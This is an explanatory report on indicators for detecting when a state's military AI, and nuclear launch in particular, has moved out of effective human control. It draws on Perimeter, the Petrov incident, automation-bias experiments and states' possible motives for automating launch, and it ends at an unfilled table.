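# Indicators for Monitoring Military AI, Including Nuclear Command Without a Human in the Loop

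## What are these indicators meant to detect?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, rank targets, plan operations and steer weapons. Much of this work is secret, and other governments have strong reasons to find out how advanced it is, especially in the few states with nuclear weapons. Monitoring military AI means collecting observable signs of this work and using them to judge whether a state is nearing a point at which war or escalation becomes much more likely. The most serious such point is a nuclear launch that no human decides. Intelligence services do most of this monitoring, though researchers can do part of it using public material.

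The method comes from warning intelligence, which tries to anticipate attacks. Its basic tool is the indicator, an observable development, listed in advance, that is more likely if a state is approaching a threshold than if it is not. For an ordinary invasion, the list might include a call-up of reservists or the movement of fuel towards a border. Warning analysts use "indication" for a report that one of the listed developments has happened. The list records what analysts expect to see, and it becomes evidence only when indications arrive and someone assesses their combined weight.

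Analysts write indicator lists by taking a scenario they can foresee, breaking it into separate events and inferring what each event would look like from outside. The CIA's *Indication and Warning*, using a Soviet mobilisation as its example, points out that such lists work only for situations that somebody has anticipated. Armies have mobilised many times, but there is no comparable record of states handing nuclear decisions to machines, so an analyst has to define the feared event carefully before listing its signs.

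### Four thresholds

A threshold is a defined change in what a military AI system does, or has permission to do, that would sharply raise the danger of war or escalation. Four of them matter most:

- (a) nuclear launch without human authorisation;
- (b) conventional military operations that run too fast for commanders to review;
- (c) an AI-aided ability to find and destroy an opponent's hidden nuclear forces;
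- (d) a national concentration of AI talent and computing power that could precede any of the other three.

Threshold (a) has a partial precedent in Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died. The United States and China have made a political statement about human control, but no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the decision, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

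Threshold (b) belongs on a list about nuclear danger because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Most of the American systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders also serve conventional missions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) discuss this as the "entanglement problem" in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. If a fast, automated conventional campaign knocked out a radar or satellite, the side that lost it could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Commanders who might have spared that target would have had no time to notice it.

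Under threshold (c), the danger comes from what AI lets humans see, even if they still make every decision. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. These weapons survive mostly by being hidden, on mobile launchers and in submarines. If one side believed the other could reliably track its weapons, it would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, ranks such tracking among the most destabilising uses of AI. His argument depends on someone achieving reliable tracking, though, which is much harder for a submerged submarine than for a truck on a road.

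Threshold (d) fits the definition only loosely, since a country that gathers chips and researchers has not yet changed what any military system does. It is included because it comes early. But it is the weakest sign of danger of the four, because nearly everything a country does with talent and computing power is civilian.

### From detection to launch

Threshold (a) lies inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. The unusually well-documented American system has more than 250 components, built up piecemeal since the 1950s. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) describes its functions in the order they would be used in a crisis. With a little more detail from Saltini and colleagues and from Cortino and Murphy, the chain has six steps.

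1. Detecting an attack. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then follow it along its path.
2. Assessing it. Software calculates where each missile will land and when, and officers check whether the alarm is genuine. The American system generates an alert only when two independent kinds of sensor agree.
3. Advising leaders. The president confers with senior advisers while software in the command centres lays out options and their consequences.
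4. Deciding. In the United States the president alone has this power. India and Pakistan give it to bodies that their prime ministers lead.
5. Transmitting the order. An encrypted and authenticated message goes out by land line, satellite and aircraft, and by very-low-frequency radio to submarines under water.
6. Launching. Two people must act together, and electronic locks keep a weapon from arming without the right codes.

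The whole sequence may have to happen very quickly. An intercontinental missile can travel from Russia to the United States in less than thirty minutes. Shanahan notes that leaders could deliberate for days or weeks in other crises but may have only minutes under launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before it lands.

Saltini and colleagues list software already used along this chain to characterise threats, track the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone polling the units, and compose the launch message once a human has decided. By their account, all of it leaves the launch decision to people. Much of it is decision support, meaning software that filters, summarises or recommends but has no authority to act. NC3 has included automation for decades, so the presence of automation alone cannot be the threshold for raising an alarm.

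Specialists disagree about whether AI has entered NC3. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that the United States was very probably integrating the most advanced AI into its NC3. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) count a tool called Pathfinder as AI in NC3. It merges data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches for attacks on North America. The dispute is partly about how sophisticated a program must be to count as AI, and where NC3 ends and ordinary military networks begin. It is more useful to ask which of the six steps a machine can complete without a person, and whether step four is one of them.

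A government might also want to automate nuclear launch to ensure that its weapons fire when ordered. NC3 has to satisfy what American officials call the "always/never" requirement, which means that weapons must always fire when the legitimate authority orders it and must never fire otherwise. Positive controls serve the first half of this requirement, and negative controls serve the second. In their table of these controls, Saltini and colleagues list a fully automated launch system as a positive control, along with hardened communications and mobile command posts.

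### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to a machine's action.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. For example, a bank may hold a payment until the customer confirms it by phone. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly find a target by itself but needs its operator to make the final decision to attack.

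With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. For example, cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes. In a military example, a ship's defence system selects and fires at a barrage of incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

When humans are out of the loop, a system acts without anyone able to approve or stop it in time. Examples include airbags and the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars after launch and destroys the ones it finds.

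The words "in time" matter in that last definition because a supervisor with a stop button is on the loop during a slow attack but effectively out of it during one that ends before he can read the screen. Threshold (b) is largely about this shift from on the loop to out of it. A person in the loop can also lose control through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

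Official terms do not match the three phrases neatly, which can mislead anyone who reads foreign or even American documents for clues. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count, so "autonomous" may mean that the human is on the loop or out of it. The Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" roughly corresponds to a human in the loop.

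American policy does not require a human in the loop for conventional weapons either, though officials and commentators often suppose it does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) sets out to correct this mistake. The governing policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The standard for nuclear weapons is stricter. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has pledged to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

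### Able, equipped, permitted

An observer of any of these systems may want to know what a state could build, what it has fielded, or what it has authorised a machine to do, and the answers often differ. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes such a case, Anduril's Altius drone. The Altius was designed to be able to run a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with the operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator was in the loop in the field. Only its users' choice limited the drone to less autonomy than it was capable of.

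The United States treats the stages separately too. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls under one of the directive's exemptions. What a unit may do with the weapon on a given day also depends on rules of engagement, which commanders seldom publish.

Evidence becomes scarcer from capability to deployment to authority. Research papers, tests and company brochures help show what a state could build, though contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Deliveries and exercises help show what it has fielded. Authority may leave no outward trace, and even combat may not reveal it. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had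 been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer denied it, and the matter remains disputed.

Warning analysts have long inferred a state's intentions from its capabilities, but this is less reliable for weapons that can already act alone. A state does not pay for a huge build-up of troops and supplies unless it expects to use them. Allowing a weapon to act alone, however, may take only an order and a changed setting, so the capability is weak evidence of intention.

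### Why software is harder to watch than missiles

A satellite can photograph a missile, which also needs silos, vehicles and test flights, but software has no distinctive shape to look for. Two Altius drones on the same runway would look identical even if only one needed an operator's consent to attack. The Pentagon's rules reflect this in a way, because an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change enough to take it outside what officials approved, even if its airframe is the same.

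Software can also change overnight. A new missile takes years to design and deploy, but a new version of a targeting program can reach a whole fleet as an update. Software is also getting faster to write. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon's formal procedures for such development took effect on 8 September 2026.

The same software also serves civilian purposes. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, arranged for researchers with security clearances at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories to test its reasoning models, a type of AI that it also sells to the public. Buying such a model, or the chips to run it, therefore shows very little about what the buyer intends to do. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sees a partial advantage in the technology's commercial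 origins, because they have left its standards and testing practices partly public, which one would not expect of a classified weapons programme.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. Armed forces adopt these tools more slowly than laboratories produce them, because they also have to change their doctrine, training and organisation. Perry World House argues that this slower pace is the one that matters for nuclear risk, and estimates that adoption takes years rather than months.

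The pace can change, however. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability. A unified command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo.

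## When has a human stopped controlling nuclear launch?

A state could automate most of the steps from detection to launch and still leave the decision to a person. It could also keep a person at the deciding step who approves whatever the machines report. So an observer needs to know what automation changes at each step, and whether the people who remain can refuse in practice.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines automated nuclear use as a computer system that could fire nuclear weapons without further human input once someone has turned it on. The person who turns it on makes that choice before the attack and has to guess what the attack will look like. One way to apply this definition is to imagine an alarm sounding and everyone on duty doing nothing. If no weapon launches, a human is at least formally in the loop. If a weapon launches but someone could have stopped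 it, a human is on the loop. If nobody could have stopped it in time, humans are out of the loop.

### What automation changes at each step

Detection already depends on machines. American early-warning systems track possible launches semi-automatically, and operators interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Even without an operator at the sensor, someone would still have to judge later whether the signal meant an attack.

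A satellite can detect that something hot has left the ground, but assessing whether it is an attack depends partly on the political and military situation. Agahi points out that an AI system may not take that situation into account. At NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, analysts check satellite alerts and can stop one from going further if they think it is wrong. Russian operators have less power to stop a warning. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) reports that an automated warning goes to the Russian leadership while an operator, on a separate channel, can argue for blocking it.

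If a program took over the analysts' work, the president would still decide whether to launch, but only the program would have identified the attack. Hruby and Miller warn that a person might not notice an error in the program's results or be able to produce an independent estimate in time. Real data on missile attacks are scarce, so developers would have to train the program partly on simulated attacks.

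Advice can narrow a decision without making it. Software that calculates the blast and radiation from each option gives a leader more information, but if software chooses which options to show, the leader may never learn what the others were. Some of this advice could come from outside the nuclear system. The Pentagon is building a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI interpreting much of the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that linking NC3 to this network is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. Hruby and Miller see a risk that a faulty analysis could pass from conventional tools into NC3 through such links.

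When the launch decision itself is automated, fixed conditions, such as nuclear explosions on national territory, trigger the launch order. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, has proposed an intermediate arrangement in which a president who believes missiles are in flight would decide at that moment what the forces should do if explosions follow and he dies. The forces would act only after several confirmed explosions and a delay of some hours. This leaves more to human judgement than a program with conditions fixed in advance, because the president would be deciding about a particular attack.

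AI could route messages, for example around damaged parts of the network. This affects whether an order arrives, but people still decide whether to give one. The danger is that the network delivers an order nobody gave. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent Soviet missile forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. About thirty command centres received it, and all but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. If machines at those centres had carried out the order, all of them would have gone on alert.

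Automating the launch step removes the crews who might question an order. The effect of automating a step depends on which neighbouring steps still have people in them. Automatic detection is fairly safe if analysts assess the result, as is automatic routing if crews can query what they receive. If a state automated all of these steps, only the leader could catch a false alarm.

### Formal and effective control

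Formal control exists when a rule or a physical lock requires a person's approval. Effective control also requires that the person has time, independent information and freedom to refuse. Governments seldom say which they mean. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) found that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all accept the idea of humans in the loop, though it is unclear how similarly they interpret it. She warns that real control may become unrealistic if a system works too fast for people to intervene or has information they lack.

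Research on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, helps make the difference testable. Drawing on earlier definitions, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists adequate awareness, decision space and the ability to intervene as requirements. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how the AI reaches its decisions. For nuclear launch, these requirements suggest four tests.

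- Time: can the person weigh the evidence before the moment for action passes?
- Independent information: does the person have at least one source that has not passed through the same software?
- Understanding: can the person tell why the system reached its conclusion?
- Refusal: can the person say no, and does that prevent the launch?

All four tests have problems. Some entirely human arrangements fail the time test. Hruby and Miller estimate that a country that might launch on warning would have about fifteen minutes to decide during an attack by intercontinental missiles. A shortage of time therefore does not show that a machine has taken over. A more useful test is whether automation has lengthened or shortened the time people had.

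Independent information helps only if people can use it. In two tabletop exercises run by Saltini's project, experts from the five states wanted separate warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data. But the exercises also suggested that AI could overload leaders with information, and many participants went back to traditional systems.

The understanding test may be too strict, because even the developers of a deep neural network often cannot say why it produced a given output. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

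The refusal test conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because an officer who can refuse a mistaken order can also refuse a valid one. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether an officer who is formally allowed to refuse would dare to.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that requiring a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because errors can get past people as well as machines. They would instead set a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example one in 10 million per year, and let each state decide how to meet it. Regulators of civil nuclear power already take this approach to reactor accidents. To estimate the probability, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and shows what happens if each safeguard works or fails.

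Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss one such error in 1,000, and officers miss one in 100 of the errors that get past the backups. The yearly probability that a false report gets past every safeguard is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is ten times the limit. If the officers trusted the system so much that they missed one error in ten, the probability would rise to one in 100,000.

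This is a good method for a government that can inspect its own system. Podvig reports that Soviet designers had a similar standard and wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But an outside observer has almost none of the numbers it requires, and Saltini and Pan concede that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failings. The four tests are cruder, but an outsider can apply them to a partial description of a system.

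### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state is known to have come to automating the decision. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, was a backup in case a first strike killed the leadership or cut it off. It relied on command missiles, rockets that broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. Podvig, Schwartz and Horowitz, and Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describe different parts of the sequence, which together look like this:

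1. The leadership issues a preliminary command. Without it, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The command also authorises a reserve command post to give that order under certain conditions.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks its communications with the leadership and the General Staff, the top military command.
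4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the power to launch passes to the reserve post.
5. Command missiles take off and transmit the order during a flight of about thirty minutes. It goes directly to the nuclear missiles, bypassing their crews.

The dispute is about what people did at step 4. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. He wrote that a small team had to be present for some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". He also described an exercise on 13 November 1984 in which a command missile relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched.

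Podvig, writing three decades later, cites Soviet documents about a fully automatic mode. The idea in the 1980s was to switch it on in a period of threat and notify the adversary, but this did not win enough support among the leadership, and according to these documents the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though he says it is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s, also describes a handful of duty officers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate.

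Podvig's account is better supported on this point because it rests on documents about the automatic mode itself. Blair's account also places people in the bunker. If their procedures were essential, there would have been no launch if they had done nothing, so Perimeter probably kept a human formally in the loop.

It is more doubtful that the officers would have had effective control, because they would have been cut off from their leaders and had little information beyond what the system's own sensors gave them. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher whom Hruby and Miller cite, has suggested that a meteorite strike could look like an American attack, or that terrorists could cut the communication lines. Under the conditions that Podvig describes, neither event could lead to a launch unless the leadership had already given the preliminary command. But the leadership might have given it in a crisis,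 since it was not itself an order to fire.

Little is publicly known about Perimeter's present state. Blair wrote in 1993 that it still existed and that Russia kept it on combat alert. Hruby and Miller, who date its deployment to 1986, reported in 2021 that it was then described as the backup to Kazbek, Russia's main nuclear command system. Analysts widely believed it still needed human authorisation. Some media reports said it used AI, but nobody had confirmed them.

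Blair compared Perimeter to an American practice called pre-delegation. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's, but pre-delegation keeps a human in the loop because the commander can still decide not to retaliate. It may make a mistaken launch more likely, though, because more people can order one.

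### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, a system that had formally entered service only nine months before. A computer algorithm indicated a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

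Some of Petrov's reasons had nothing to do with the satellite picture. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and did not expect the United States to start one with only a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened.

Podvig calls the danger in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks that the alarm went to the General Staff automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it. Alarms had reached that level before, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. The most serious step they could take was the preliminary command, after which Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. In the popular version, by contrast, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, and *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes him as deciding not to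 alert his superiors.

The Petrov case shows that an automated assessment can be wrong even when the equipment passes its checks, and that a person with a separate source of information can catch the error. It is weaker evidence that people will generally catch such errors, because Petrov had a picture to look at and good reason to distrust the computer. A more reliable system would have given him less reason for doubt. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Improving a warning system may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

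### Automation bias

In 2003 two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people, partly because its automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones failed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice made matters worse by favouring the automatic settings. The operators were still in the loop, but the organisation had taught them to defer to the machine.

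Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching was sometimes correct, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often they made mistakes.

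Kahn and colleagues later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured errors in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
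| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, perhaps because of their training, though the study could not establish the cause. Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, although some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

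Answering a survey for a few bonus points in a university course is very different from responding to a nuclear alert. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine misses something and the people relying on it fail to act. It suggests that most people do not accept a machine's advice blindly. But even the cadets' 8 per cent would be a very high failure rate for a safeguard against nuclear war, unless other safeguards worked independently of it.

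### Four minutes to accept a recommendation

Suppose an AI model combines satellite, radar and intelligence data, classifies the data as showing an attack under way and recommends a nuclear strike. The president has four minutes to approve the strike. No weapon launches unless he does, so his government can truthfully say that a human is in the loop.

In four minutes, the president can say yes or no but can't order a new analysis, so his control depends largely on what happened earlier. If officers have already compared the model's conclusion with the original radar and satellite data, and any who disagree with it can tell him, he has independent information. But if the same model merged the data, assessed the attack and drew up the options, he can only endorse or reject its conclusion. He then has formal control but very little effective control, even though the rules about who decides haven't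 changed.

A president could still refuse on general grounds, as Petrov partly did. A surprise attack in peacetime is implausible, which alone might make him doubt the model. But in a serious crisis an attack would seem much more plausible, so this safeguard would be weakest when he most needed it. Saltini's tabletop exercises suggested that leaders trust an AI's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe.

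Much of the pressure in this case comes from launch on warning, because a president who waits may lose his missiles. This problem is older than modern AI. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, describes warnings by Blair and others that a failure in the warning system could cause an accidental launch. Soviet leaders could reduce the pressure by waiting for confirmed explosions, because they expected enough of their missiles to survive. Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. A leader who can wait may have more control, even with a poor model, than one who has an excellent model but only four minutes to decide.

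### A nuclear-armed drone that has lost contact

Humans may also stop controlling a weapon after launch. Ballistic missiles do not communicate with anyone in flight, but Hruby and Miller do not count them as fully autonomous, because people choose the target and course beforehand. Hruby and Miller say full autonomy would include changing course, avoiding interceptors, identifying a target, loitering or returning home without human involvement. They found no nuclear weapon with this kind of autonomy in 2021.

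Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, may come closer to operating without human control. Russian President Vladimir Putin announced both in 2018. Poseidon's warhead is so powerful that precision hardly matters, and Hruby and Miller think the vehicle would probably travel to a preset place. Burevestnik could supposedly stay in the air for days and perhaps loiter or change course. As of 2021, Russia had not disclosed how much either weapon would do by itself. The United States planned to let its new B-21 bomber fly without a crew on some missions, but not nuclear ones.

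A nuclear-armed drone with this kind of endurance could lose its radio link. If people had already ordered it to strike a fixed target, they made the decision to strike, although they can no longer call the drone back. If it was on patrol waiting for orders, control depends on what its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact, and the decision stays with people if it flies home.

A nuclear-armed drone that attacks when it loses its communications link takes humans out of the loop. It would have fewer safeguards than Perimeter, which needed evidence of nuclear explosions as well as silence from the leadership. Enemy jamming or a broken antenna could be enough to start a nuclear attack. In an intermediate case, people order an attack but the drone finds its own target, such as a group of warships. People would then have decided to use a nuclear weapon without deciding exactly what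 it would destroy.

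## Why might a state automate nuclear launch?

A leader who automates nuclear launch gives up control over his country's most destructive weapons and accepts some risk of a war nobody chose, so he would need a strong reason. He might fear that an enemy will kill him before he can respond, or that new missiles will leave him too little time to decide. He might distrust the officers who would otherwise act for him, or want an opponent to believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out.

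Outsiders can rarely see inside a nuclear command system, but they can often see conditions that give a state more reason to automate launch, such as a rival's new missiles or a purge of generals. These conditions help observers decide which states to examine first, but they do not show that a state has automated anything, because a government can deal with the underlying problems in other ways.

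### Losing the leadership

Strategists call an attack on a country's leadership "decapitation". The argument for automating against it has four steps:

1. An enemy may be able to kill the leaders, or cut their communications, before they can order retaliation.
2. If nobody else can give the order, the country's surviving weapons will stay unused.
3. An enemy who knows this may be tempted to strike first.
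4. A machine that can order retaliation without the leaders removes the temptation.

A state might automate nuclear launch in case an enemy kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. That risk depends on weapons and geography, which determine whether an enemy could strike in time, and on the country's rules about who else can give the order. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the substitute must be a machine. A government can authorise officers in advance, as American presidents did during the Cold War, or send submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, which tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists.

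The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation. According to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), the United States learned of the system and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. A rival's declared targets can therefore strengthen or weaken the motive to automate. That motive should be strongest in a state that has few command posts and few weapons able to survive an attack, and whose rival keeps accurate missiles close to the state's capital or talks openly about killing the state's leaders.

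### Shrinking warning time

Lowther and McGiffin's article is the best-known American case for automation. Their main argument is that leaders have less time to respond to an attack than they used to. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that a president might soon be unable to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order before the weapons landed.

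Under the proposal, the president could decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. This would go further than Perimeter, because the software would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons while the president might still be alive and reachable.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles carried by road and rail. It could strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three but did not insist on automation. They admitted that AI fails often and that a learning system cannot be trained on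 real nuclear wars. Their main concern was that the United States had no adequate plan for shorter warning times. In March 2024 they returned to the subject in the online magazine War on the Rocks with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes that warning time is shrinking much. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which is launched on a ballistic missile and then glides to its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Russia's Poseidon underwater vehicle might destroy a port, but it could hardly reach the air force base in Nebraska. American submarines at sea could still retaliate even if the capital were destroyed.

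*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, takes the opposite view of glide vehicles. Because they manoeuvre around sensors, they get much closer before anyone detects them, which could leave only a few minutes to decide. The warning time probably depends on the defender's equipment. Heat-sensing satellites can detect the launch of the missile that carries the glide vehicle, but a country that relies on ground radar may see only the last part of the flight. The motive to automate should therefore be stronger in a state that lacks such satellites and has a rival with fast missiles nearby.

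Faster conventional war may add to the pressure to automate nuclear launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that as AI speeds up conventional fighting, a country might fear losing so quickly that its leaders could not respond. A rival's automation of its conventional forces is therefore another condition to watch.

For the United States, O'Brien has the better argument. A state needs to launch very quickly only if it expects to lose its weapons by waiting, and submarines on patrol make that loss unlikely. He also points out that an automated system would depend on sensors and communications that an enemy would be trying to deceive or destroy. Removing people would save time when the data are least reliable.

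### Distrust of subordinates

A leader who fears being killed in an attack could authorise officers to retaliate after his death, but he may not trust them. An officer might use the weapons without permission or refuse a valid order. The leader might prefer a machine because it has no political ambitions and feels no fear.

There is much less evidence for distrust as a motive than for fear of decapitation. Schwartz and Horowitz mention distrust only as a reason outsiders might believe an autocratic regime's claim to have automated launch. Distrust can also discourage automation, because a leader would have to rely on engineers and officers to build the system, maintain it and switch it on. A suspicious leader might decide it was safest to keep the codes himself.

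Visible conditions that might lead a state to automate launch include purges of missile commanders, political officers in launch units and a separate chain of command that reports directly to the leader. These also fit a leader who is tightening his personal control with no interest in automation. They are more worrying if he also has reason to fear a decapitation strike, because he then needs a way to launch after his death and trusts nobody to do it.

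### Making a threat believable

A state that invades its neighbour might threaten a nuclear attack on anyone who helps the victim. A helper with its own nuclear weapons may not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The American strategist Thomas Schelling thought that a state could still frighten its opponent by raising the risk of a war that neither side wanted. He compared the two sides to climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where a slip could pull both of them over.

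Automation could make a nuclear threat more credible. A leader may back down from a suicidal attack, but a computer would not unless someone had programmed it to. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

A state might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more credible by giving up the ability to back down. This works only if the opponent knows about the automation and believes that leaders can't override it. A leader could secretly keep an override, and an opponent who suspected this might ignore the threat. The motive should be strongest in a state that is losing a conventional war, or that has seized territory and fears that a stronger alliance will take it back. Explicit nuclear threats from the state's leaders would be further reason to suspect this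 motive.

### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. In the scenario, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

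In one version of the story, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and the automated system was on. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his order.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 people each read one version, with milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

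| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
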